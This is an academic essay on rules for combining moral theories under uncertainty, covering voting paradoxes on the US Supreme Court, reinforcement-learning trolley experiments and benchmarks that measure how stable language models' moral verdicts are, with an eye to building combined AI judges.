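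A bigger problem for the weighted sum is that it needs a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden about a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Total utilitarianism approves of this and average utilitarianism does not, but neither theory contains an exchange rate between total and average happiness. If one unit of each counts the same, the weighted sum recommends the policy to anyone who is less than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. If the rate is instead set so that the two theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines the verdict in almost every real decision.

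My Favourite Theory doesn't need exchange rates between theories, but it does need a way to count them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, and who could kill one person to save ten. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, and it implies that she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different kinds of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. Both imply that she should kill, but non-consequentialism is now her favourite theory, so the verdict flips. An engineer could cause the same flip by replacing one component with two near-copies that share its weight.

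Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied that two theories count as one if you are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. The versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories, and Tracy must follow utilitarianism even though she is 98% sure it is wrong about the choice in front of her. Gustafsson has since replied that anyone who thinks the 98 versions belong together must be relying on some better way of sorting theories, which My Favourite Theory could use instead. This is a fair reply, but nobody seems to have supplied a better way of sorting them.

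My Favourite Option doesn't mind how anyone divides up the theories. It is sensitive to the list of options, however, as another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases shows. Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | convict | retrial | acquit |
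| 34% | retrial | acquit | convict |
| 31% | acquit | retrial | convict |

Under My Favourite Option, Julia convicts, with 35%. If she were unable to acquit, she would order a retrial, with 65%. Being able to acquit the innocent man therefore changes her decision from a retrial to a conviction.

### The Borda rule and its critics

MacAskill and colleagues want a rule that uses the whole of each ranking, and for theories that only rank options they recommend a Borda count weighted by credence:

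score of an option = sum, over all theories, of credence × (number of options the theory ranks below it − number it ranks above it)

In Julia's case, the retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. She therefore orders the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. The rule doesn't require a common scale and, like the unweighted count, it can't produce a cycle within a single ranking.

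The Borda rule's verdict can change when an option is added or removed. An employer is choosing among three applicants, with 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. Under each theory, an applicant gets one point for every applicant ranked lower, multiplied by the percentage credence in that theory. C gets 110 points, A gets 100 and B gets 90, so C gets the job. If A withdraws before the decision, B beats C by 60 points to 40, even though the employer has learned nothing about B or C and each theory still ranks them in the same order.

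With only two options, the Borda rule picks the one with more credence behind it, which is majority rule. The employer's three pairs therefore form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever applicant a rule picks from all three, another applicant beats that one when those two are the only options. So any rule that settles pairs by majority and picks a single winner from three must sometimes change its verdict when a third option is added.

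The rule could avoid these reversals by counting every conceivable option rather than only the available ones. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this because nobody could work out how an option ranks among everything conceivable. They also argue that some of the usual objections to such reversals are weaker here. For example, voters can exploit a Borda count by misstating their preferences, but moral theories cannot do this. That argument does not address whether the person who draws up the list of options could influence the result.

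Duplicate options cause a similar flip. A runaway train is about to hit five workers, and Sophie can divert it towards one worker, push a large man in front of it or do nothing. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks diverting first, pushing second and doing nothing last. The other 60% is split evenly between two Kantian theories, which both rank doing nothing first. One ranks diverting and pushing equally, and the other ranks diverting above pushing. Diverting wins with 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. But if Sophie can turn the switch left or right with the same effect, and she counts these as two options, doing nothing wins with 60 points to 50 for each way of diverting.

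To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. They then add up the sizes of the options ranked above and below each option, instead of counting those options. If diverting has a size of one third, each way of turning the switch gets one sixth, and diverting beats doing nothing by 16⅔ to 13⅓ in both versions.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to assign these sizes. A badly chosen measure would make the verdict depend on irrelevant facts about the situation, such as how many ways the switch can turn. Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule treats a ranking as if it contained quantities. A theory might rank lying as worse than breaking a promise without specifying how much worse, yet the rule gives every step in the ranking the same value. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social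 Choice*, makes a related complaint that the ordinary Borda count is highly sensitive both to minor variants of an option and to options that are worse than another on every ranking. Nehring proposes giving the comparisons unequal weights that depend on the rankings.

Tarsney's alternative is the McKelvey uncovered set. One option beats another if the theories that rank it higher have more total credence than those that rank it lower. Leaving ties aside, option A covers option B if A beats B and everything that B beats. The rule accepts every option that no other option covers. In Sophie's case, doing nothing beats each alternative by 60% to 40% however many ways the switch turns, so adding a duplicate doesn't change the verdict. In the employer's case, no applicant covers another, so the rule accepts all three and the employer has to choose by some other method. The rule is steadier than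 the Borda rule, partly because it sometimes accepts several options without choosing between them.

The uncovered set belongs to a family of rules that always choose an option if it beats every other option. MacAskill and colleagues reject all of these rules because greater confidence in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. In their example, a commander must get aid through enemy territory. One popular rule in the family picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which at first is to arm her soldiers heavily. After hearing arguments for a strict non-consequentialist theory, she raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4, and the rule now selects bombing a munitions factory. But the non-consequentialist theory ranks bombing the factory below arming the soldiers heavily.

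Tarsney's rule mostly escapes this objection. On the commander's original credences, it accepts the heavy weapons, the bombing of the factory and the bombing of a hospital. After the change, it still accepts the heavy weapons and the bombing of the hospital, but it replaces the bombing of the factory with a plan to travel moderately armed, which the strict theory ranks highest.

Some moral theories don't fit any of these rules well. Tarsney (2020) argues that moral theories differ in structure as well as content. For example, some leave certain options unranked, and some evaluate an option differently depending on what else is available. When a theory's evaluations depend on the available options, adding an option may change the verdict even under a rule that ignores irrelevant alternatives, because the theory's evaluations have changed. For theories that leave options unranked, a more recent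 proposal replaces the Borda count with approval voting, in which each option is either acceptable or unacceptable under each theory.

### Equal influence and bargaining

When theories do measure how much better one option is than another, but in units that nobody can compare, the Borda rule wastes information. Variance voting keeps the proportions within each theory and rescales the theory as a whole:

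score of an option = sum, over all theories, of credence × (choice-worthiness − the theory's mean) ÷ the theory's standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation describe the theory's scores for the options under consideration. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory's scores the same spread, and theories with equal credence then have what MacAskill and colleagues call equal say. Takeshita and colleagues used a version of this method when they divided scores by their standard deviation.

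An older proposal by Ted Lockhart rescales moral theories so that their best options all have equal value, and so do their worst. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can go wrong if the rescaling covers all possible situations. An absolutist theory puts every act in one of two classes, so telling a lie is as bad as anything can be. In a utilitarianism with limits, the worst outcome might be 10 billion lives of agony. Lockhart's rule treats the lie and the agony as equally bad. Someone with 99% credence in this utilitarianism and 1% in the absolutist theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where their own family is hiding. Equalising the theories' variance instead reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because its values all lie at the two extremes and so have a large spread.

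MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer a version of variance voting that rescales each theory's scores over only the available options. With two options, every theory then scores one as +1 and the other as −1, whatever is at stake, so variance voting, like the Borda count, picks the option favoured by the majority of credence. It therefore has the same cycle across pairs, which they accept, and the same sensitivity to added options.

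The moral parliament, an idea of Nick Bostrom's that Newberry and Ord developed, replaces the calculation with imagined bargaining. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can trade votes or propose compromises before they vote. They bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide:

chance of an option = its share of the votes

The delegates' belief that a draw will decide the vote gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, since a small party might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an almost universally rejected option from winning by luck. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, but they cannot be certain because the result depends on how the delegates bargain.

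Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when it votes on each pair of options separately. It can also choose a series of decisions that is worse than some other series according to every theory, because its votes don't reflect that a choice can be trivial for one theory and crucial for another. Bundling decisions together reduces this problem. Bundling all of life's decisions into one would remove it, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

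| Rule | Can its choices form a cycle? | Does it need a common scale? | Can an added option change the verdict between the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choice-worthiness | no | yes | no |
| My Favourite Theory | no | no | no |
| My Favourite Option | across separate choices | no | yes |
| Borda rule | across separate choices | no | yes |
| Variance voting | across separate choices | no | yes |
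| Moral parliament | across separate choices | no | yes |

The entries in the table assume that each theory is free of cycles and assesses each option independently of the others. Those for the Borda rule and variance voting also assume that these rules consider only the available options. My Favourite Theory looks best in the table, but it does so by ignoring every theory except one.

### The price of following the leader

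Following the leading theory can have a cost by the standards of every theory involved. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone who has a credence of one half in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument. The argument will raise the credence of one theory to ½ + e and lower the other to ½ − e, where e is less than ¼. The choice that follows depends on which theory the argument supports:

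| The argument supports | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | steady | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | steady | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory takes the bold option in both cases, because the theory that has just pulled ahead always prefers it. To assess that plan from the start by theory 1's standards, Gustafsson assumes that theory 1 is true. The chance that the argument will support it is then ½ + e, so the plan's expected value is

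(½ + e) × 5 + (½ − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e

Always choosing the steady option is worth 4. Since e is less than ¼, this is better than following the leader, and the calculation for theory 2 is identical. If e is 0.1, following the leader is worth 3.4 according to each theory, and staying steady is worth 4. The argument never compares one theory's units with the other's, so a defender of My Favourite Theory can't reject it for making such a comparison.

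My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance voting fail in the same way, because with two options they all give the verdict of the theory with more credence. The weighted sum gives the steady option if a unit counts the same on both theories.

One reply Gustafsson considers is that someone could choose a plan at the start, when neither theory recommends being bold in both cases, and stick to it. But this means ignoring moral evidence that arrives later, and Gustafsson sees no reason why one moment should have authority over the rest. The second objection seems weaker for software, because the release of a version is a natural time to fix a plan. The first still applies if the developers have learned something since the release.

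Another reply is to have the Borda rule or variance voting calculate its scores over a wider set of options. If the set includes all possible options, the scores may be undefined because there are infinitely many. Including all the plans that were available at the start lets both rules avoid the loss, but it makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer available.

A critic might also object to the figure of ½ + e, arguing that the chance of each kind of news should stay at one half whichever theory is true. This would not rescue the bold plan, because its value would fall to 3. Gustafsson also shows that, with different payoffs, the same way of calculating would count against the weighted sum even when everyone agrees on a common scale. The result does not depend on the odd feature that the news determines which choice comes up. In a longer version where chance determines the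 choice, following the leader yields 5 + 3e and a steady plan yields 6, which is more for any e below ⅓.

MacAskill and colleagues had answered an earlier argument of this kind by saying that the loss depends on whether people should look ahead and choose the best sequence, which is a separate question from how to weigh theories. They also doubt that circular preferences expose anyone to exploitation. Gustafsson thinks very little reasoning backwards from the last choice is needed to answer that doubt.

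Gustafsson concludes that the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but that the weighted sum avoids the loss with any set of rates, as long as they never change. Someone who builds a combined judge therefore has a reason to choose one set of rates and keep it, even if they cannot justify it over the others.

### Trolley problems in a small simulation

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested some of these rules in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, on tiny grids based on the trolley problem. The experiments are small and dated by current standards, with a single training run for each variant, but they are useful because the payoffs are simple enough to check by hand.

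In the basic grid, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism gives −1 for diverting and −X for doing nothing. The deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes, gives −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. When X is 10, the weighted sum favors diverting if the credence in utilitarianism is above 10%. Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied the deontological scores by 10. This leaves the theory's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to about 53%.

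Nash voting is one of the two rules compared that don't need a common scale. Each theory gets the same number of votes, and a learning program casts them to get the best results for that theory. The action with the most votes, weighted by credence, wins. In the basic grid, both programs learned to cast all their votes for their preferred action, so the theory with more credence always won, whether there were two people on the track or ten. The stakes had some effect when each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, because a program could then get better results by saving votes for a more serious case.

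Another grid adds the option of pushing a large man onto the track, and diverting the trolley now hits two people:

| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is an obvious compromise if X is large, but Nash voting essentially never chose it. It switched directly from doing nothing to pushing the man when the balance of credence shifted far enough. Variance voting did choose to divert. If X is always 10, diverting wins under the formula above at any utilitarian credence from about 0.23 to 0.88, so a small change in credence can move the verdict only to a neighbouring option.

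In another grid, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. With a common training method, the agent often told the lie and then did not push, which was bad on both theories. The method had estimated the value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but the deontological theory outvoted it there. The problem almost disappeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory's estimates on what the combined agent would actually do next.

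### The option nobody chooses

Variance voting also has a weakness, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" button to the basic grid. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, so it ranks last under both, and the agent never presses it. But adding the button made the agent divert the trolley much less often.

To see why, suppose in a simplified version that X is 2 or 10, equally often. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, which keeps their rule sensitive to the stakes even when there are only two options. Without the button, the variance of the utilitarian scores is 0.25 when X is 2 and 20.25 when X is 10. The average is 10.25, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 3.2. The deontological scores have a variance of 0.25 in both situations, so their standard deviation is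 0.5.

When X is 10, diverting is 9 points better on the utilitarian scale and 1 point worse on the deontological scale. With u for the credence in utilitarianism, the agent diverts the trolley if

u × 9/3.2 > (1 − u) × 1/0.5

This holds when u is above about 0.42. The button raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to about 139.8 and that of the deontological scores to about 4.5. The condition becomes

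u × 9/139.8 > (1 − u) × 1/4.5

and the threshold rises to about 0.78. An agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism therefore saves the ten people when there is no button and lets them die when there is one.

Both theories lose influence over the trolley choice because the objection to doomsday now takes up much of each theory's fixed spread. Utilitarianism loses far more because its spread before rescaling grows about 44-fold, while the deontological spread grows only ninefold. The theory with the stronger objection to the terrible option therefore has less influence over everything else.

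Deleting any option that every theory ranks below another is not a reliable remedy. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday would keep the button from being deleted, even if its credence were tiny. Adding the button doesn't change the result of Nash voting, but Nash voting still neglects the stakes and avoids compromises. Choosing a theory by lottery at each step is worse, because if a theory with 0.1% credence favours the button, there is about a 63% chance that the agent will press it at least once in 1,000 draws.

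The other situations the agent meets can also change a verdict, even without a new option. Without the button, an agent with a utilitarian credence of 0.45 diverts the trolley from ten people if half of its cases involve only two. If every case involves ten, the utilitarian standard deviation rises to 4.5 and the threshold to 0.5, so the same agent lets the ten die. In a hospital, one patient's treatment would then depend on what had been at stake for the others.

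Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which variance voting never settles. The spread of each theory's scores depends on the situations the agent meets, and those depend on what it chooses. When the agent adopts either of two actions, the situations that follow give the other action the higher score, so training swings back and forth between them. A policy of choosing each action half the time would be stable.

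A designer can prevent these flips by calculating the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of reference cases, and never updating them. Variance voting then becomes a weighted sum with constant exchange rates, which also avoids Gustafsson's loss. If the scale comes from the version without a button, adding a button leaves the threshold at 0.42. But the reference cases now determine the exchange rate. The threshold is 0.5 if they all have ten people on the track, and 0.78 if the simplified version includes doomsday among its options.

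## What multi-member courts show

Worked examples and small simulations can show how a verdict swings, but appeals courts have long combined the votes of several judges in cases where people depend on the verdict. On the US Supreme Court, nine Justices have one vote each and the majority decides who wins. The Justices publish their reasons, so outsiders can often work out why two similar cases ended differently.

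In 1982 Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that some inconsistency in the Court's decisions is inevitable, however careful the Justices are. He was replying to critics who had long complained that the Court contradicts itself, many of whom blamed the Justices. He assumed that each Justice has studied the law properly, holds a consistent position and always votes for it.

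### Two cases that six Justices thought identical

Easterbrook's best example concerns double jeopardy, the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. In *United States v. DiFrancesco* (1980), the Court let a prosecutor appeal to seek a heavier sentence. Five months later, in *Bullington v. Missouri* (1981), it refused to let a prosecutor seek a heavier sentence at a second trial, although that trial was going to happen anyway. Both votes were 5–4. Six Justices thought the two cases raised identical problems, but the views of the three who disagreed determined both results.

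If each of those three sided with the prosecutor in one case and against the prosecutor in the other, the totals allow only one pattern:

| Number of Justices | May the prosecutor seek more in *DiFrancesco*? | And in *Bullington*? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| Court | yes (5–4) | no (5–4) |

The six split evenly in both cases, so the three who saw a difference decided the results. One of those three drew the distinction in the opposite direction and was in the minority both times. Only two of the nine Justices therefore agreed with both of the Court's decisions, although nobody voted inconsistently. An appeal does differ from a new trial, and one can argue about whether that difference justifies a change of verdict, but a majority of the Court thought it did not.

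In 1981, the Court also reached opposite results in two car searches. It excluded marijuana that police had found in wrapped packages under the deck of a station wagon, but it admitted cocaine from the zipped pocket of a jacket on a back seat. Six Justices again thought the cases required the same treatment.

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered whether state juries must be unanimous in criminal cases. Eight Justices held that state and federal courts must follow the same rule, and five held that federal juries must be unanimous. Justice Lewis Powell was one of the five, but he thought that the states could differ, and his vote decided the case in favor of allowing non-unanimous state verdicts. One Justice's vote thus led the Court to require unanimity in federal trials but not in state trials, a combination that the other eight Justices rejected.

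### Precedent and the order of cases

The obvious remedy is precedent, the practice of following earlier decisions. Easterbrook tests it with an example in which nine Justices must decide whether a constitutional right to privacy stops states from banning abortion, and whether it stops them from regulating sexual conduct between consenting adults. Three Justices read the right broadly and would strike down both kinds of law. Three think it never covers sexual matters and would uphold both. The other three weigh privacy against other interests and would strike down the abortion ban but uphold the law on sexual conduct.

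Without precedent, the Court strikes down the abortion ban 6–3 and upholds the law on sexual conduct 6–3, even though six Justices think the cases are alike. Suppose instead that the Court follows precedent. If the abortion case comes first, the Court strikes down the ban 6–3. In the sexual conduct case, the Justices then ask only whether it is like the abortion case. Six think it is, so the Court strikes down that law too. If the sexual conduct case comes first, the Court upholds that law, and then upholds the abortion ban because the same six Justices think the cases are alike.

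Precedent keeps the hypothetical court from deciding similar cases in opposite ways, but it also makes the meaning of the Constitution depend on which lawsuit arrived first, a form of path dependence. Easterbrook remarks that no sensible theory of constitutional interpretation would leave the law to such an accident. The real Court did not follow precedent this strictly. It protected abortion in 1973, in a decision it has since overruled, but in 1976 it let a state prohibit certain private sexual activity.

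Precedent has a stranger effect when judges are divided among three rules. In another of Easterbrook's examples, nine Justices disagree about how to apply the US Constitution's ban on laws "respecting an establishment of religion". Three want to forbid all public aid to religion (A), three would allow any law that is neutral between religious and other groups (N), and three want to balance several factors (B). Given their second choices, majorities prefer A to N, N to B, and B to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

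Suppose the Court never reconsiders a rule it has rejected. If the lawyers in the first case argue for A and N, the Court adopts A. In the next case somebody proposes B, which beats A, and B remains the law because the Court has already rejected N. If the first case is between B and N, the final rule is A, and if it is between A and B, the final rule is N. The final rule is always the one that nobody proposed in the first case. When the first case is between A and N, the three Justices who favour A might foresee this and vote for N, which would secure their second choice instead of their last.

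People can exploit the order in which a group makes decisions. Easterbrook cites an experiment by Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who arranged the order of a flying club's decisions so that it bought planes only a minority of members wanted.

Easterbrook would relax precedent whenever three or more positions compete, and accept the resulting contradictions. A strict rule of precedent would also prevent the Court from correcting plain mistakes, and a rule with exceptions for mistakes would protect few precedents. His view seems right for a court that cannot choose the order of its cases, but it means that precedent only replaces contradictory rulings with rulings that depend on that order.

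### A precedent that applies but does not prevail

Precedent can also produce a contradiction within a single case. Before relying on an earlier decision, the Court must decide whether that decision should still stand (is "good law") and whether it applies to the new case. If both answers are yes, the Court should uphold the precedent. Friedman and Weymark analyse cases in which majorities answer yes to both questions and a majority still votes against upholding the precedent, in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (2021). Cohen had described the problem in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010).

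Cohen's main example is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007). In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Court had let taxpayers challenge spending by Congress that allegedly broke the ban on establishing a religion. In *Hein*, taxpayers wanted to challenge conferences that the executive branch had paid for out of its general budget:

| Number of Justices | Is *Flast* good law? | Does it apply to *Hein*? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
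|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (7–2) | yes (6–3) | no (5–4) |

Judging by their opinions in 2007, the nine Justices who decided *Hein* would have let the taxpayers in *Flast* sue by 7–2. They stopped the taxpayers in *Hein* from suing by 5–4, although six of them saw no relevant difference between the two cases. Friedman and Weymark show that this pattern is a special case of the doctrinal paradox. It also has the same structure as the double jeopardy cases.

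Most earlier work on such paradoxes looked for cases with at least two separate legal issues. Cohen points out that almost any case can produce one, because somebody can nearly always question the precedent behind it. Neither side in *Hein* had asked the Court to overrule *Flast*. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas raised the idea themselves and persuaded no one else. But they also thought *Flast* applied to the case, so if they had accepted it as good law, the taxpayers would have won 6–3. Cohen therefore advises lawyers to attack precedents more often, since persuading one judge may be enough to turn a losing case into a winning one.

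Cohen found eleven instances from before 2010 by searching for decisions without a majority opinion, narrowing them to those that mentioned overruling a precedent, and reading the rest. Friedman and Weymark ran a similar search for 2010 to 2018. Of the 19 decisions they read, only *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012) looked like a twelfth instance.

An earlier case, *Hibbs*, had let state employees sue over leave to care for sick relatives, and Daniel Coleman wanted to sue over leave for his own illness. Four Justices accepted *Hibbs* and thought it applied. Three accepted it but thought it did not apply, and Thomas thought it was wrong and did not apply. Scalia also thought *Hibbs* was wrong but left open whether it would otherwise have covered Coleman. Friedman and Weymark infer from Scalia's writings on equal treatment and judicial discretion that he would have said yes. If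 so, a 7–2 majority accepted *Hibbs* and a 5–4 majority thought it covered Coleman, yet he lost 5–4. If Scalia would have said no, there was no paradox. The inference is plausible, but Friedman and Weymark claim only that the case is arguably an instance of the paradox.

Contradictory majorities also cause problems in later cases. In *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949), the Court held 7–2 that the District of Columbia is not a state for the purpose of certain federal lawsuits, and 6–3 that Congress could not give federal courts cases beyond those the Constitution lists. It nevertheless voted 5–4 to let residents of the District bring such suits. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, some later courts followed the votes on the issues, while others followed the outcome.

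### How often courts cycle

None of these decisions is a proven cycle. *Bullington* and *DiFrancesco* each had two possible results, and Easterbrook accepts that Arrow's theorem does not apply to only two. Three majorities in those cases contradict each other: one for the prosecutor in the first, one against the prosecutor in the second, and one for treating the cases alike. Easterbrook's best example therefore supports the claim that careful judges can form an inconsistent court, but Arrow's theorem does not explain the inconsistency.

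In *The Irrational Supreme Court*, Meyerson (2005) reports that nobody had identified an actual cycle on the Court, despite frequent claims that cycles affect it. Meyerson presents the first example, but argues that Arrow's theorem is not a significant cause of irrational rulings and that the doctrinal paradox is a far more serious one.

Even that is uncommon. Earlier scholars had found about twenty instances before Cohen added the eleven. Hitt (2019), in *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, uses a wider category that includes decisions in which no reason had majority support. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that an earlier search by Hitt found 146 decisions between 1946 and 2010 in which the majority's reasons contradict its verdict or fail to support it. That is a little over two a year. Easterbrook counted 94 full opinions in the 1969 term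 and 138 in the 1980 term, so the rate was probably around 2%. The true rate may be higher, because Hitt's search missed some cases. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* used an AI model to search for one type and, after checking by hand, added 11 decisions to the five of that type on Hitt's list, though some of the 11 date from after 2010.

Documented cycles are much rarer than this, but court records are a poor place to look for them. Confirming a cycle requires knowing how the Justices rank all the positions, and they usually defend only the one they chose. Cohen illustrates the difficulty with *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Four Justices thought the law was an unconstitutional taking of property. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought it instead denied the company due process, and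 the remaining four thought it did neither. The Court ruled against the law 5–4, although majorities rejected each objection to it.

Suppose the first four justices rank the positions A, B, C and the last four rank them C, A, B. If Kennedy's ranking is B, C, A, then A beats B 8–1, B beats C 5–4 and C beats A 5–4, which is a cycle. If his ranking is B, A, C, then A beats both of the others and there is no cycle. Whether there is a cycle therefore depends on Kennedy's second choice, but the votes in the case are the same either way.

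Judges may also conceal conflicts. Friedman and Weymark recount David Post and Steven Salop's suggestion that Scalia kept quiet about an issue in a 1989 case because answering it would have exposed a doctrinal paradox. They also cite a conjecture, from a study of France's Constitutional Council, that one member drafted a 1985 decision in a way that obscured such a paradox. The Council releases full minutes of its deliberations after 25 years. Neither suggestion is proven, but an ordinary published opinion would not reveal this kind of concealment.

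Bargaining could remove other cycles before publication. Collazo argues from Arrow's theorem, in *Applying the Rule of Law Subjectively*, that judges can reach majority opinions only by trading on how strongly each feels. This claim is too strong, since many combinations of views produce a consistent majority without trading. But Justices do compromise, as Easterbrook notes of their efforts to reach unanimity in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

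A single judge can also produce a circle of rulings, so it can be a mistake to blame voting for one. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, describe a writer who would run into a fire and be seriously burned to save a treasured manuscript. If gangsters threaten to burn the writer unless he helps rob a bank, the law excuses him for helping, so he helps. If they threaten only the manuscript, the law does not excuse him, so he lets them destroy it. He prefers burns to losing the manuscript, robbery to burns, and losing the manuscript to robbery. A single judge applying the law of duress would approve all three choices.

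Cycles on the Court are probably uncommon, since many cases have only two serious positions and the Justices have similar legal training. Almost no cycles have been documented, but this is only weak additional evidence that they are uncommon, because most would leave no trace in the published opinions.

### What carries over to AI judges

The arithmetic of these cases depends only on the votes, so it would be the same for nine language models. The frequency of contradictions is harder to apply to models, partly because the Supreme Court selects difficult cases. Easterbrook supposes that 2% of all cases are hard. A Court that hears 100 cases would then have only 20 hard ones to choose from if lower courts decided 1,000, but could hear only hard cases if they decided 50,000. A hospital assistant handles every patient's case, including the many on which its components agree, so its overall rate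 of contradiction should be lower. On hard cases the rate could be higher, because components that vote separately cannot compromise as Justices do.

Gaps like those in the record are much easier to fill for an AI panel. A developer can ask each component to compare every pair of options and judge every reason, without showing it the others' answers. With three components and three options, that takes nine comparisons. Finding the equivalent of Kennedy's second choice then takes one more question. The developer can also measure path dependence directly by clearing the system's memory and presenting the same cases in reverse order. The Court can't be tested this way, because that would require going back to 1973 and giving it the case on sexual conduct first.

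A Justice can decline to address an issue, as Scalia did in *Coleman*, but a language model will usually give an answer even if the issue played no part in its verdict. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question. The developer therefore has to ask the questions in different forms and check whether the stated rankings predict the component's actual votes.

An assistant that consults its own past verdicts faces the problems of precedent. Suppose it told one patient the diagnosis immediately, and a very similar patient now arrives. The rules component treats the earlier verdict as right and applies it to the new patient. The outcomes component also treats the earlier verdict as right, but treats the new patient as different. The care component treats the patients as alike, but the earlier verdict as wrong. Two of the three components support the earlier verdict and two treat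 the patients as alike, yet they vote two to one against telling the new patient immediately.

Easterbrook's defence of the Court is weaker for software. He thinks it fair to demand consistency from each Justice but not from the Court, because the Court could guarantee it only by giving up something essential, such as the equal weight of every Justice's vote. The components of an AI judge have no comparable claim to an equal vote. A designer who finds contradictory majorities can give one component the final word in those cases, or replace the vote with a sum of scores on a fixed scale.

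## Benchmarks that change a moral case slightly and watch the verdict

Because a language model can judge a case any number of times, researchers can change one detail and see whether the verdict changes. Nearly all the benchmarks that do this test single models, which could be components of a combined judge.

### How researchers build the tests

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva started with 2,939 quarrels posted on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum in early 2025. A language model then rewrote each post in eleven ways, with instructions not to change the conflict itself. Three edits were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two retold the story from another point of view, and six added a remark that might sway a reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and found the original conflict intact in all of them.

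Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged each original post three times, and its most common verdict on that post served as the reference. The flip rate is the share of edited posts on which the model's verdict differed from the reference. The models made 129,156 judgments of edited posts.

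The runs are repeated because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a verdict can change even when the post doesn't. GPT-4.1's three runs disagreed on 3.9% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%. Setting temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the disagreement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers to a general, non-moral request is better. Even at temperature zero, two runs of the same judge model disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. All the disagreements came from about 13% of comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 39% of the time.

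A careful benchmark subtracts this noise from its result. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, show one way to do it. They gave nine models simulated jobs, one of which was to monitor an industrial site where a leak is developing. The model can step in at once or wait for a legal review, as its instructions require. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of the scenario at each of five levels of harm and ran every combination 100 times. For one level of harm, let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of runs in which the model steps in under the five paraphrases, and let p̄ be their average:

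observed variance = sum of (pₖ − p̄)² ÷ 4

expected noise = p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ 100

excess variance = observed variance − expected noise (or 0, if that is negative)

stability = 1 − √(average excess variance over the five levels ÷ 0.30)

The variance of five such shares cannot exceed 0.30, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the shares are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 at every level. The observed variance is 0.00625 and the expected noise is 0.0025, which leaves an excess of 0.00375 and a stability of 0.89. With only ten runs per paraphrase, the expected noise would be 0.025, which is more than the whole observed variance, so the same shares would give a perfect score of 1. Researchers therefore can't use a small test to distinguish a model that responds to wording from one whose verdicts vary at random.

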